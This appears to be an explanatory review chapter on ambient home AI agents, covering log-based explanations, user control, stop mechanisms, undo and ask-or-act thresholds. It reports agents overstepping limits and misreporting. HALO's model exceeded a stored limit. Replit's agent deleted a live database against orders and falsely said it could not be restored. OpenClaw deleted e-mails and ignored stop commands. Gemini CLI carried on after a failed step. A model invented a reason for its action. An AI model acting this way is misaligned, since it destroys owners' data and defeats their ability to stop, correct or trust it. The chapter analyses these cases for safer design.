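| 17:41 | Thermostat called: target changed from 20 °C to 16 °C |
| 17:42 | Thermostat response: change made |

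Saving energy appears nowhere in the log, so the model may have added it because it is a common reason for turning down the heating. The answer also leaves out Tom's remark and presents "nobody was at home" as a fact, although the agent had only inferred it from two phones and a sensor in the hall.

The log also supports accountability. The agent's reply suggests that no one else influenced the change, but a remark of Tom's may have. If so, Tom should probably know that the agent can treat a complaint over dinner as an instruction. Ines also now knows that he complained, and he may have preferred to tell her himself.

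The log lists what the model received before the agent acted, but it doesn't show how much each item influenced the decision. To find out, the company could use the method that researchers use to test explanations, and run the decision again from the saved inputs without Tom's remark. If the agent then leaves the heating at 20 °C, the remark probably changed the decision. Since a model's output varies from run to run, a fair test would repeat this many times with and without the remark, using the version of the model that made the original decision.

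People won't read raw logs, and an agent that runs all day produces long ones. A model can summarise them, but a summary can go wrong in the same ways as any other explanation. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, measured how often this happens. They collected 548 logs from agents that answered questions, mostly by searching the web, reading documents and doing calculations, and compared two ways of explaining what an agent had done.

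In the simpler method, a model reads the whole log and writes an explanation. The proposed method first breaks the task into separate requirements. At each step, a model proposes whether the agent treated a requirement as met and whether the log contains evidence that it was, and must cite a log entry to support each proposal. Ordinary software then discards proposals with invalid citations and compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence. If the agent acted as though a requirement was met but the log contains no evidence for it, the software labels that requirement "ungrounded". A model then writes the explanation and may use only the checked report.

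Human raters rejected 46% of the explanations written straight from the logs as unfaithful, but none of the 32 that came from checked reports. An AI judge was satisfied overall with 83% of the explanations written straight from the logs, while the human raters were satisfied with 22% of them. A company that used a model to check its agent's explanations could easily conclude, wrongly, that they were fine.

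The human ratings covered only 32 logs, and a small, cheap model wrote every explanation, so a stronger model would probably do better without the extra steps. Vineis and colleagues also tested research tasks rather than homes, where the evidence is messier. But the comparison used the same model in both conditions, so the difference came from making the model cite the log.

For the heating, their method would turn "the house is empty" into a requirement and look for evidence of it. Two absent phones and a quiet hall don't establish that it is empty, so the method should label the requirement ungrounded. The explanation could then tell Ines that the agent treated the house as empty because both phones were away and the hall sensor had detected no movement. Laksa's users wanted little detail, so that sentence is about the right length, with the log entries available to anyone who wants them.

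Logs can't explain what the agent never recorded. This log contains nothing about Tom's mother, because nothing the agent checked could have detected someone asleep upstairs without a phone. But Ines knows his mother is there, so when she reads that the agent relied on two phones and a hall sensor, she can see the mistake immediately, much as a thermostat's owner can tell from the temperature on the display that the air conditioning has broken.

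## Control: who takes the initiative and who can stop it

Ines can turn the heating back up as soon as she sees the mistake, but the agent may turn it down again tomorrow, and she may start checking the thermostat every time she comes home. People use "control" to mean at least four things, and turning up the heating gives her only one of them.

| Kind of control | Meaning | What it would be for Ines |
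|---|---|---|
| Setting preferences | Telling the system in advance what to do | "Keep it at 20 °C while Tom's mother is staying" |
| Approving an act | Deciding on one act before it happens | Answering yes or no when the agent proposes 16 °C |
| Stopping an act | Halting or overriding what the system is doing | Turning the thermostat back up |
| Feeling in charge | Believing that the system does what she wants | Going out without wondering what it will do |

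A person can have the right to refuse everything a home system suggests and still hardly be in charge of their own home. *Breaching the future* (Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues, 2019) presents two stories about a man called Donald, whose home system flags his car's emissions as a problem. In one, the system sends the car to a recycling company and orders him a bicycle. In the other, it only gives advice, and Donald can refuse every suggestion, but messages about his car, his cholesterol and his cigarettes reach him around the house all day until he gives in.

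### Three levels of initiative

In 2003, Louise Barkhuus and Anind Dey published the best-known experiment on how much initiative people want a system to take. They compared three levels. With personalisation, users specify in advance how an application should behave in a given situation. With passive context-awareness, the application shows users what it has sensed and they decide what to change. With active context-awareness, the application makes the change itself. For example, a phone could go silent in meetings because its owner had set that rule, show her that a meeting seems to have started and let her silence it, or silence itself when it senses a meeting.

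Dey and Häkkilä (2008) describe the method in *Context-Awareness and Mobile Devices*. Barkhuus and Dey split people into three groups and gave each group the same phone services, some real and some hypothetical, but at a different level. Every day the participants reported how they would have used each service that day, whether it would have been useful, and what reservations they had. The study ended with interviews.

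Barkhuus and Dey found that people felt less in control as the services became more autonomous. They had expected people to prefer personalisation for that reason, but people preferred the context-aware versions. They concluded that people will accept a lot of autonomy as long as the usefulness outweighs the loss of control. Dey and Häkkilä suggest that mobile phone owners already make this trade, since anyone can call them at any time. Writing one's own rules also has a drawback. According to *Context-Aware Telephony and Its Users*, phones ring at the wrong moment largely because their owners forget to update the settings.

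Dey and Häkkilä report the direction of these differences but not their size, so their account doesn't show how much control people were willing to give up for a given gain in convenience. Each group also judged only one of the three levels, so the preference is inferred from differences between groups, and nobody compared all three directly.

Barkhuus and Dey also conjectured that people may end up switching such services off. In the extracts Nova quotes in *User experience of automation on context-aware applications*, they write that loss of control "can result in users turning off a service" and that participants who liked the services at first "might become frustrated". Their study couldn't test this because the services were hypothetical. Barkhuus describes the equipment in her thesis as "pre-prototype technology". Finding out whether people abandon real services requires studies of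 homes.

### A thermostat that learned from every correction

The Nest, which went on sale in October 2011 for $249, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It built a heating and cooling schedule from the temperature adjustments its owners made during roughly the first week, then kept adapting it. If its motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours, a feature called Auto-Away let the temperature drift to a level the owner had chosen for an empty house.

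Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had bought a learning thermostat. Ten households also kept a diary for three weeks. Most participants were satisfied overall, but mainly because of the display and the phone app. Nine said the thermostat remembered their settings well enough, and many of them kept regular hours or a steady temperature. Eight said the learning did not work well.

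One man was content with his Nest thermostat in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of uninstalling it. His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked the heat, so he turned the temperature down for her, and the thermostat treated this as a new habit. He felt he had lost control of it and said, "I can't train it to make different assumptions." Another owner called the device arrogant because it would change a temperature he had set for the evening.

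Each turn of the Nest's dial overrode the current temperature and also set a preference for later days, and owners had no way to do the first without the second. This made the override less useful than it is on an ordinary thermostat, where someone who turns the heating down for a guest only has to turn it up again when the guest leaves.

Auto-Away caused the opposite problem, because it acted when it failed to detect anyone. One man working at home noticed that the house had warmed to about 80 °F (27 °C). He set the thermostat back to 73 °F and switched Auto-Away off, then walked past the thermostat once an hour for six hours to make sure it registered him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out. He regretted switching Auto-Away off but kept it off because he expected it to go wrong again. In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away failed at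 least once to come on while everyone was out.

Only one of the 19 households had abandoned the Nest altogether, while others found workarounds. After a week of playing with the dial, one owner found the schedule "all over the map", erased it and from then on made no more than three changes a day to suit the thermostat's learning. Months later he deleted some temporary settings, the learning stopped, and he assumed it was his fault.

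Barkhuus and Dey's conjecture is therefore about half right. Frustration with lost control was common, but people more often switched off one feature, or limited the information they gave the device, than stopped using it. The buyers were mostly affluent and technically skilled, and 18 of the 19 people in charge of the thermostat were men. These owners probably tolerated more than most people would, and they had just paid about $200 more than the price of an ordinary programmable thermostat.

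### People who did not install the system

Other members of these households often used the Nest as they had used the old thermostat. They thought they were only making the room warmer, but they were also changing the schedule. One father set his schedule by hand to prevent this, since he believed his family chose needlessly high or low temperatures and forgot to change them before going out. A man who lived with two other people couldn't work out how everyone's adjustments together would affect the schedule.

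Better controls can also help the person who didn't choose the system. One woman, whose partner was the main user, had found their previous thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer to avoid touching it. She found the Nest easy to adjust and liked checking the temperature from her phone. Its simple interface would have helped her even without the Nest's learning features.

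Scott Davidoff and his colleagues had met the same difficulty in fieldwork with twelve dual-income families. *Socially Aware Requirements for Smart Home* (2006) criticises smart home research for concentrating on technical problems and neglecting the family. Smart home systems are designed for one user with one set of wishes, but two parents may want contradictory thermostat rules. Davidoff and his colleagues argued that programming gives people control of devices, but families want more control of their lives.

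Families may not know what to program. Salovaara, Bellucci and colleagues (2021), in *Programmable Smart Home Toolkits Should Better Address Households' Social Needs*, studied families who spent six weeks with a kit for building their own automations. Even with a lot of help from the researchers, the families struggled to think of needs that automation could meet, apart from social ones, which came up in every home. Within households, some members designed the automations while others only lived with them.

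For *Home Automation in the Wild*, Brush, Lee and colleagues visited 14 households with home automation to learn why so few people had it after three decades on the market. They named four barriers: the cost of ownership, inflexibility, and the difficulty of managing the system and making it secure. Cheap devices and spoken commands have since lowered the cost of ownership, and language models should make these systems more flexible because people can say what they want in their own words.

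Managing a smart home is still hard. For *Control in Context* (2026), Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues surveyed 43 smart home users and interviewed eight of them. About half used voice commands and a third used routines, which change several devices at once. One interviewee with nearly 50 devices relied heavily on central control but said it was hard to remember what each device was called. A babysitter is even less likely to know the names, and would have little chance of turning off the hall light without a wall switch.

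An ambient agent could remove this difficulty by working out which light she means. But it would then have to decide whether a babysitter's request applies only to tonight or changes the household's rule. The Nest's designers never gave their thermostat a way to check with users whether a change was temporary or a new rule.

### What people hand over to an agent

The Nest took the initiative in only one narrow area. VisionClaw, the agent on smart glasses, can do far more but waits for its wearer to speak. Liu and colleagues sorted the requests they made in their own daily use into six kinds.

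| Kind of request | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Looking things up | 30% | Asking about the person they were about to meet |
| Shopping | 19% | Adding a product in their hand to an Amazon cart |
| Saving | 16% | Making a calendar entry from an event poster |
| Communicating | 14% | Archiving every unread e-mail except one person's |
| Recalling | 12% | Asking what they had eaten that week |
| Controlling | 9% | Turning off a light from bed, or running a saved workflow |

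Most of these acts do little harm if they go wrong. The wearers drew the line at purchases and important e-mails, which separated acts within the same category. Shopping was the second most common use, because wearers could put something in a cart without buying it. One participant wrote and sent whole e-mails by voice, and others posted to group chats. Whether an e-mail was high-stakes depended on who would read it, so a single permission for all e-mail would be too loose for some messages and a nuisance for the rest.

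The laboratory results complicate Barkhuus and Dey's finding that control falls as autonomy rises. The 12 participants felt least in control with the glasses that could only answer questions, even though they did every task themselves when wearing them. Liu and colleagues suggest that people feel more in control when they have less tedious work to do. But all three of their systems waited for a request and differed only in who did the work, while Barkhuus and Dey varied who decided that something should happen. People may feel a loss of control only when they give up the initiative, and not when they give up the labour. Twelve people are too few to settle this, but this interpretation fits complaints from Nest owners about changes they hadn't asked for.

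Some participants still wanted to do some tasks themselves. One said that "you will always have to double check", and Liu and colleagues connect such remarks particularly with socially sensitive tasks such as writing e-mails. The work and the decision are hard to separate in these tasks, because most of what the sender of a difficult message has to decide is how to word it.

### Help that nobody asked for

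The next step for such agents is to speak without being asked. In Weiser's *Scientific American* article, a clock offered Sal coffee once a morning. Participants in Barkhuus and Dey's experiment worried about getting many such offers a day, with several applications competing for their attention while they were busy. Fifty devices that each sent one unrequested message a week would interrupt their owner about seven times a day, even if every message was reasonable.

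An agent should offer help only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. Let *p* be the probability that the person wants the help, *b* the benefit if they do, and *h* the harm of interrupting them if they don't. The condition is then *pb* > (1 − *p*)*h*, which means that *p* must exceed *h*/(*b* + *h*). If an unwanted interruption does as much harm as a welcome one does good, the agent needs to be more than 50% sure that the person wants the help. If it does three times as much harm, the agent needs to be more than 75% sure.

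How disruptive an interruption is changes from minute to minute. In *Some Problems with the Notion of Context-Aware Computing*, Thomas Erickson describes Susan, who is finishing a sales pitch when her screensaver starts and her slide dissolves into abstract shapes. Ten minutes later, the screensaver would have bothered nobody. Many suggestions are just as useful after a delay, so an agent that is unsure whether to interrupt can often wait until the person stops what they are doing. Urgent ones, such as a reminder to leave for the airport, have to be delivered on time.

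Unwanted offers also become more annoying with repetition, so the eighth in a day bothers people more than the first. Recent tests of agents provide little evidence on this. The HALO benchmark did not test it, and VisionClaw never spoke first. The most relevant result is that Coco's false alarms rose about fivefold as it learned from simulated users. Its combined score improved greatly, but a person who dislikes interruptions might have preferred the original version.

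Yang and Newman wanted designers to aim for "constrained engagement", meaning that a system occasionally needs a little thoughtful attention from its owner. They expected people to live with dozens or even hundreds of intelligent services, each needing some of that attention. A single agent has an advantage over Weiser's scattered devices because it can hold back several messages and deliver them together at dinner time, or drop most of them.

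### Control or results

Bellotti and Edwards thought that systems must defer to people, and Nilsson and colleagues found similar expectations when they showed 32 people utopian and dystopian scenarios of automated homes. The participants expected to be able to understand, coordinate with and control such a home, and they expected it to respect social norms. But they were university staff and festival visitors reacting to deliberately absurd stories, so their answers are better evidence of what people object to in principle than of what they would accept in exchange for a lower heating bill.

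Others hold that people want a warm house and a small bill, and will gladly stop thinking about the thermostat. Much of the evidence supports this. Barkhuus and Dey's participants preferred the services that made them feel less in control. Koehler, Ziebart and colleagues (2013) gave ten people feedback on their energy use and remote control of their heating for three months. The participants liked the system, but controlled their heating with 78.8% accuracy, an improvement of only 6.3% over not having it. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* used metered data from a pilot that ran in Washington State from 2013 to 2015, and found that Nest thermostats saved a significant amount of energy in the average home. The savings varied widely, and some people chose less economical temperatures than before.

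The owners Yang and Newman interviewed were much less sure that they had saved anything. One joked that he had played with the thermostat so much that he might have spent an extra $300. The clearest savings came from people who looked at their energy records and made a decision. One man saw that his air conditioner was running for ten or more hours a day, raised the setting by one degree, and cut the running time to six or seven hours. He didn't mind being a little warmer because he had chosen it. The interviews are weaker evidence than the meters of what the average home saved, but they do indicate that owners couldn't tell whether they were saving, which matters even to someone who cares only about results.

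The people who gladly gave up control had mostly given up the chore of starting and approving things. They complained when they tried to take control back and couldn't. The owner who called his Nest arrogant objected that it wouldn't stay at the 75 °F he had chosen for the night, though he didn't mind it choosing temperatures. So the results view is right that most people want to set and approve little, and the control view is right that they must be able to stop a system and have it stay stopped. An agent that takes initiative well will reduce the need to start and approve things, but people will need to be able to stop it just as much.

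Almost all of this evidence comes from people who had bought the device, built it or volunteered to discuss it, and who could get rid of it. A tenant whose landlord installed the thermostat might value the right to set it much more.

### Where a stop has to reach

An ordinary thermostat senses the temperature and controls the heating from one place on the wall, and anyone in the house can operate it. Zaidi and colleagues describe how smart homes have added steps between person and device. A command may go straight to the device, or through the manufacturer's hub, the manufacturer's cloud service, and a platform such as Google Home that covers many brands. Each extra link lets people control more from one place but adds something else that can fail. Of their 43 respondents, 65% had had a device that didn't work as intended. People then tended to switch to controls closer to the device, and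 half of all respondents had restarted it. One interviewee opened an app to check that the heating had really come on "rather than just trust it".

A physical switch still works well for lights and heating because it doesn't need a network, an account or the right name for the lamp. Manufacturers should keep it even when an agent does most of the switching. A physical switch is less good at stopping the agent itself. The part of VisionClaw that carries out tasks runs on a Mac or a rented server, so taking off the glasses stops the camera, but a task that has already reached that computer can carry on. Alexa's microphone button has the same limit. It stops the speaker from listening but doesn't affect an order that is already on its way.

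Such an agent therefore needs a stop command that reaches the computer where it runs, cancels unfinished tasks and disables any triggers that let it start work by itself. Owners also need to be able to withdraw its access at the shop or the e-mail provider, in case the agent itself malfunctions.

An override works only if someone notices the problem in time. In Erickson's other example, Tom stops his rented car beside a newsrack and gets out to buy a paper. The car detects a closed door and a running engine, and locks itself. Tom realizes at once what has happened, but he is already locked out. An agent can do more than that before its owner notices. On average, each VisionClaw request triggered 3.2 uses of software tools; 29% triggered four or more, and one triggered 27. The wearer couldn't see these steps, so in practice an override could only come after the last of them. Some of these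 actions can be undone and some can't, and that matters more for how much an agent may do unasked than the quality of its stop button.

The Nest had no equivalent of "don't do this again". Yang and Newman proposed a related remedy, exception flagging, in which owners mark an input the system should not learn from. The man with the pregnant daughter could have turned the temperature down and flagged the change as temporary. Yang and Newman recognized that people don't always know at the time that they are making an exception, and that it is unclear when to ask them about it afterwards.

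Language models make this much easier. Ines can say in one sentence that the house should stay warm while Tom's mother is visiting, which gives the agent both the reason and the end date. The agent still has to work out whether that includes, for example, the bedrooms at night or an afternoon when all four of them are out. It can briefly repeat its understanding so that she can correct it.

An instruction kept only as a note in the agent's memory may not hold, because it competes with everything else the model reads. In HALO, one of the strongest models found a stored limit on what it could send and exceeded it anyway. A lasting refusal is safer in ordinary software that checks each action before it happens. This is simple for the heating, because a thermostat can reject any target below 18 °C, whatever the agent concludes about who is at home.

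Rules are much harder to enforce when the agent uses general tools. Of the tool uses in the VisionClaw trial, 32% were commands to the computer's operating system and 31% were actions in a web browser. An agent can use a browser to read a recipe, buy a sofa or delete a photo album, so a program that can only allow or block the browser can't enforce "never buy anything without me". That rule has to be enforced at the point of payment, for example with a shop account that has no saved card, or a card with a low spending limit that only Ines can raise.

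## Error recovery: noticing, undoing and repairing mistakes

A low card limit stops an agent from buying a sofa, but not from ordering the wrong milk, misreading a receipt or turning the heating down while someone is asleep upstairs. To recover from such a mistake, someone has to notice it, find its cause, undo its effects and prevent a repeat. When Ines turned the thermostat back up, she undid only the effect she could feel. The agent still had the house recorded as empty, and a burglar alarm that used the same record would have stayed armed.

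Ubiquitous computing researchers gave errors little thought at first. In *Making Sense of Sensing Systems*, Bellotti, Back and colleagues (2002) found hardly any discussion of errors in the field's publications. The designers of two of the prototypes they examined had not mentioned that errors were possible. Bellotti and colleagues suggested that this was because nobody had yet built a sensing system whose mistakes mattered much.

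### What a screen does for recovery

Desktop software already had good ways of dealing with errors, such as progress bars, highlighted files and the undo command. These were so familiar that it was easy to forget they had been designed to solve problems. Bellotti and colleagues argued that the problems return when there is no screen.

| Step | With a screen | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The wrong word appears where the user is looking | The result may be in another room, or on a computer the user never sees |
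| Finding the cause | The selected file and the chosen command are both visible | Any of several devices may have picked up a remark or gesture |
| Undoing | One command reverses the latest change in the open window | The user has to say which act to reverse, and on what, before it is too late |
| Preventing a repeat | A settings page lists the rules | A remark may have become a rule without anyone seeing it |

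Sound can help people notice some mistakes in time to stop them. In a system called Digital Voices, devices exchanged data as audible tones, slowly enough for people to follow. Someone who heard an unwanted transmission begin could cancel it, but couldn't tell from the tones whether the content was correct. The Listen Reader, a children's book that played sounds as readers moved their hands over its pages, needed no error recovery because readers could do nothing wrong. That works for a museum exhibit with a few functions, but not for an agent that can use a web browser.

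### Failures that make no sound

VisionClaw wearers had trouble telling a running task from a failed one, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a lack of suitable sounds or visual cues. Slow replies made this harder. The median reply took 8.4 seconds when the agent used no tools and 15.5 seconds when it used a browser, so ten seconds of silence might mean that the agent was working, that the connection had dropped or that the agent had missed the request. Only about 2% of the 555 requests, or roughly 11, never got a reply, but after a few such failures a wearer has reason to doubt that the agent is working whenever it is silent.

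Some of the missing information was already on the wearer's phone, because VisionClaw's app tracked unfinished tasks and handled those that ran out of time. The phone or glasses are also a better place for an alarm than the agent itself, since an agent that has crashed can't report the crash. The device could make one sound when a task finishes and another when no result has arrived within a set time.

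Agents can also fail to notice their own mistakes. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, described asking Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move his files into a new folder. By his analysis, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead, so each file overwrote the one before it. Gupta could read the agent's commands on his screen, but he discovered the loss only when he looked for the folder.

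A simple check would have caught this. After creating a folder, an agent can list the directory to confirm the folder is there, and after adding something to a shopping cart, it can read the cart's contents. VisionClaw once warned a wearer about a duplicate item in a cart. Such checks take a few seconds each and help most when nobody is watching the agent.

### A home has no systems administrator

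Edwards and Grinter (2001), in *At Home with Ubiquitous Computing*, pointed out that homes have no technician to call about a fault, as offices usually do. They imagined a family who turn on the radio one weekend morning and hear nothing, because the neighbours' new wireless speakers have connected themselves to the nearest stereo, which is the family's. The neighbours wake up to the family's radio programme. If the speakers were wired, either household could find the cause by following the cable, but they may not realise that wireless speakers can play sound from a stereo in another house.

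Edwards and Grinter described "accidentally" smart homes, where people buy devices one at a time and nobody designs the whole. They doubted that owners would learn to manage these homes, since many people already avoid plumbing and electrical repairs. A columnist in IEEE Internet Computing (2007), who served as the household's administrator, needed a diagram of the devices, services and data stores to keep the family's media and information available. In *The Ins and Outs of Home Networking*, Grinter, Edwards and colleagues concluded that home networks should work without advanced knowledge and be visible to the people who live with them.

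Faults are also harder to trace when a system makes inferences. In Edwards and Grinter's account, a system that shares notes automatically takes four steps: it detects badges in a room, infers that a meeting is happening, infers that people want to share their notes, and publishes them. A badge left on a desk can set off all four steps, but the person who finds the notes online sees only the last one. If each step were right 95% of the time, and errors were independent, all four would be right only about 81% of the time.

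A language model could now do much of the administrator's job, which is one of the clearest improvements since 2001. It can read error messages, look up a manual and explain in ordinary words that the speakers have joined the wrong stereo. But when the agent itself is faulty, the household can't rely on it for repairs. For example, an agent that has lost its connection can't help anyone restore that connection. Owners would still need a way to check the state of the system without the agent.

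### Seamful design

Designers can make faults easier to understand by showing where a system's knowledge or coverage runs out. *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing* (Chalmers and MacColl, 2003) developed Weiser's call for "beautiful seams" into seamful design, which lets people see and use a system's gaps. Its everyday example is the signal indicator on a mobile phone. A caller who sees one bar knows why the line is bad and can move to a window.

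Chalmers and MacColl learned the value of showing uncertainty from their own mistake. In a Glasgow exhibition, one visitor carried a handheld computer while two others joined through a website and a virtual model of the rooms. Ultrasonic sensors located the first visitor to within about half a metre 50% of the time and within 1.83 metres 95% of the time. The system showed the others this estimate as an exact position, so the visitor sometimes appeared to jump by up to two metres. Chalmers and MacColl thought an area on the map would have been more useful than a point.

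People can use a gap in sensing to their advantage once they know about it. In a chase game in Sheffield in 2001, runners in the streets pursued online players across a map. By the second day the runners had learned where satellite positioning was poor, and they waited for players to enter areas where it was good.

Chalmers and MacColl list four policies for handling uncertain information. A system can show only what it knows to be correct, show everything as if it were correct, show the uncertainty, or exploit the uncertainty to make people stop and think. An agent that reads a crumpled receipt could use the third policy and mark the price it couldn't read, so that the owner could check that one number while still holding the receipt.

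An agent has too many gaps to show them all. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper about explaining language models to non-experts, argues that designers have to choose which parts to open, and that the choice depends on what people are meant to do with them. The blurred price is worth showing because the owner can correct it, whereas most phone users have no use for the name of the mast carrying their call. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Seamful XAI*, warn that hiding an AI system's imperfections can leave users unable to limit the damage from its mistakes, which applies especially to agents that act out of sight.

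### Making mistakes cheap to undo

To undo an action, a person has to be able to identify it. Bellotti and colleagues noted that both the action and the thing it affects need some representation that the user can pick out. A VisionClaw wearer's requests led the agent to use software tools about 32 times a day, so "undo that" could refer to many actions. A wearer willing to take out a phone could choose the right one from a numbered list. Otherwise the agent has to describe what it is about to reverse, which takes time and may introduce another misunderstanding.

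Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an e-mail to the wrong person or saving one document over another, two examples that Bellotti and colleagues gave in 2002. E-mail programs have since partly solved the first problem by delaying messages. Gmail can hold a message for up to 30 seconds after the user presses "send" so that the user can cancel it. The same delay would do little to help someone who dictated the message to an agent while brushing their teeth, unless the agent read the recipient's name aloud.

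Designers can also limit the effect of a wrong guess. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read e-mail and guessed whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting. When it guessed yes, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. When it couldn't identify the day, it showed the whole week. Even a wrong guess usually left the user close to the right page. If the user ignored an offer, LookOut's animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz wanted it to behave like a courteous butler, a model that Weiser had attacked seven years earlier.

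The principle also applies to agents. An agent that puts groceries in a cart has done most of the shopping, and the user can catch and fix its mistakes with a glance and a tap. If the agent also pays, the user has to return the wrong items.

Owners also have to know what they can undo, and the agent may be a poor guide to that. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when, he reported, it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, though he had told it to change nothing. The agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback feature and it worked. The company's chief executive apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up on data he could recover, so owners should be able to undo changes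 without going through the agent.

### When to act and when to ask

Asking first prevents some mistakes, but it takes the owner's time whether or not the agent was about to make one. Bellotti and Edwards proposed a rule with three cases:

- If there is only slight doubt about what the person wants, the system should act and give them an effective way to correct it.
- If there is significant doubt, the person should confirm the act first.
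- If the system has no real basis for a guess, it should offer the available choices.

Bellotti and Edwards's example was Microsoft Word, whose AutoCorrect and AutoFormat features change spelling and layout as people type. Most of the changes are right, so it is sensible to make them immediately. But most people Bellotti and Edwards knew often found the features infuriating, because it was so hard to stop them or to correct a wrong change. Word handled every change as if there were only slight doubt about it. Even when it was guessing, it didn't ask or offer alternatives, so people had to correct the same thing repeatedly. Word users could at least see the changes, but someone who dictates a message to an agent has no text to look at if it wrongly "corrects" a surname.

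The rule doesn't specify where slight doubt ends. Horvitz had already supplied a method for deciding this, which compares the expected value of doing nothing, asking and acting. LookOut was trained on about 1,000 messages, some relevant to a calendar and some not, to estimate the probability that a user wanted to schedule something. It did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, acted if it was above a higher one, and asked if it was in between. Users could set both thresholds.

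A simplified version of the method counts only time. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's intended act is right, *c* the time asking takes, and *h* the time lost to a wrong act, including noticing and repairing it. Acting without asking loses an expected (1 − *p*)*h*. Asking takes *c*, if the person always rejects a wrong proposal. Acting therefore loses less time on average when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*/*h*.

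Suppose the user takes 10 seconds to answer a question from the agent. If a mistake would waste two minutes of the user's time, the agent should act without asking when it is more than 91.7% likely to be right. If a mistake would waste an hour, the threshold rises to 99.7%.

But people don't reject every wrong proposal. If they catch only a share *q* of them, the rest get through even when the agent asks, and the threshold becomes 1 − *c*/(*qh*).

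| Cost of a wrong act | Threshold if people catch every wrong proposal | Threshold if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.917 | 0.833 |
| 1 hour | 0.997 | 0.994 |

The mistakes are just as harmful, but the threshold falls because when people answer carelessly, a question gives less protection for the same 10 seconds. In the experiment by Malkin and colleagues, people approved just under a quarter of requests that made no sense, which puts *q* at about three-quarters after only a few minutes of use. Constant questions could push *q* so low that, by this calculation, the agent might as well stop asking. It would do better to ask less often and to point out the likely mistake in the question, for example by naming both Sarahs in the owner's contacts.

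There is also a lower limit on *p* for asking. If a correct act would save the owner one minute, a 10-second question is worthwhile only when *p* is above one in six. Below that, LookOut would have done nothing unless the user clicked its icon, and then it would have shown a menu. Offering choices, as Bellotti and Edwards suggested, suits someone who has already turned to the system for help.

An agent that acts 50 times a day and is right 95% of the time makes 2.5 mistakes a day on average, or more than 900 a year, and only about one day in 13 passes without any. Whether it should ask before acting depends on how long the mistakes take to fix. If each takes two minutes, fixing them takes five minutes a day, while asking about all 50 actions, at about ten seconds each, would take more than eight, so the agent should act without asking. If each takes an hour, fixing them takes two and a half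 hours a day, and the agent should ask first.

On a real day, some mistakes are worse than others. If mistakes in two of the 50 acts could each waste an hour, asking about those two takes 20 seconds and saves an average of six minutes. An agent therefore has to estimate how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. The three-way rule sorts acts by doubt alone, so it leaves out how bad a mistake would be.

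### Where the calculation fails

The calculation depends on an accurate *p*, which is hard to check when the stakes are high. If someone would give up 12 days, or about a million seconds, to get back a deleted photo archive, *p* would have to reach 0.99999 before an agent deleted it without asking. At 50 acts a day, an agent with that success rate would make a mistake about once every five and a half years, so nobody could confirm the figure from experience in time to use it. A fixed requirement to ask is better than an estimate for acts that nobody can undo.

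The calculation also assumes that the person interrupted by a question is the person harmed by a mistake. When the agent turned the heating down without asking, it saved Ines 10 seconds, but Tom's mother got cold. An agent that minimises its owner's lost time would count that harm as zero. Even if the agent counted it properly, Ines can't always answer for someone else. An agent about to e-mail a friend's medical news to a group should check with the friend, even if the owner approves.

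Finally, the 2.5 mistakes a day are an average, and the mistakes may come in clusters because they share a cause. An agent with the wrong address for the owner's office will get every delivery, taxi and calendar entry for that office wrong until someone corrects the address.

### Mistakes in an agent's memory

VisionClaw's wearers saved grocery receipts by looking at them and asked the agent what they had bought, sometimes long afterwards. In the laboratory, the system often misread the small print on receipts. Wearers can easily correct such an error while they are holding the receipt, but a month later they may no longer have it, and the agent states a wrong total as confidently as a right one.

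Ding and colleagues describe several dangers in their survey of always-on agents. Old summaries can override fresh evidence. Condensing a record can remove the exact date or reference number that a later task needs, while the summary still looks sound. In one ordinary session, an attacker can plant false information that takes effect long after the session ends. Checking the current request for problems doesn't help in any of these cases, because the fault is already in storage.

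Deleting the faulty memory may not be enough either, because conclusions drawn from it can remain. The agent could have turned Tom's remark about the hot house into a general preference for cooler rooms, which would remain after the remark was deleted. To correct everything that depended on the mistake, the agent needs a record of where each memory came from and what it later influenced. Rollback means returning both the memory and its consequences to an earlier state, and the survey calls it the "rarest capability" in the field.

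An agent can also make mistakes because it has lost an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described letting OpenClaw, the agent that carries out tasks for VisionClaw, look at her e-mail. She had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent began deleting messages and ignored the orders to stop that she sent from her phone, so she had to run to the computer to halt it. By her account, the inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its working history, and her original instruction was lost in the process.

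The agent responded by writing the rule into its memory file, but this safeguard repeats the original weakness. Removing the agent's permission to delete e-mail would have been more reliable. Yue had sensibly built up trust gradually with a test inbox, but it was too small to reveal a fault that appeared only in a full-size one.

### When the company ends the service

Owners can't repair a device if the fault is that its maker has stopped supporting it. Edwards and Grinter suggested the telephone network as one solution for homes that have no system administrator. Experts look after the complicated parts in the network, so the phone at home can stay simple for decades. Most of today's assistants follow this model.

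Telephone companies had obligations that gadget makers mostly lack. Edwards and Grinter listed regulation among the reasons household services were so dependable, since many Western countries could punish a utility that failed to deliver. Nest bought the maker of Revolv, a $300 smart home hub, and shut down the service in May 2016, which disabled hubs that were not broken.

Humane's AI Pin, a $699 assistant that people wore on their clothes, was also shut down, and faster. It went on sale in 2024. In February 2025, Humane announced that it was selling much of its business to HP and would disconnect the pins ten days later. Functions that needed no connection, such as checking the battery level, would still work. Humane also said it would delete customers' remaining data, so owners who missed the deadline lost their stored data as well as the assistant.

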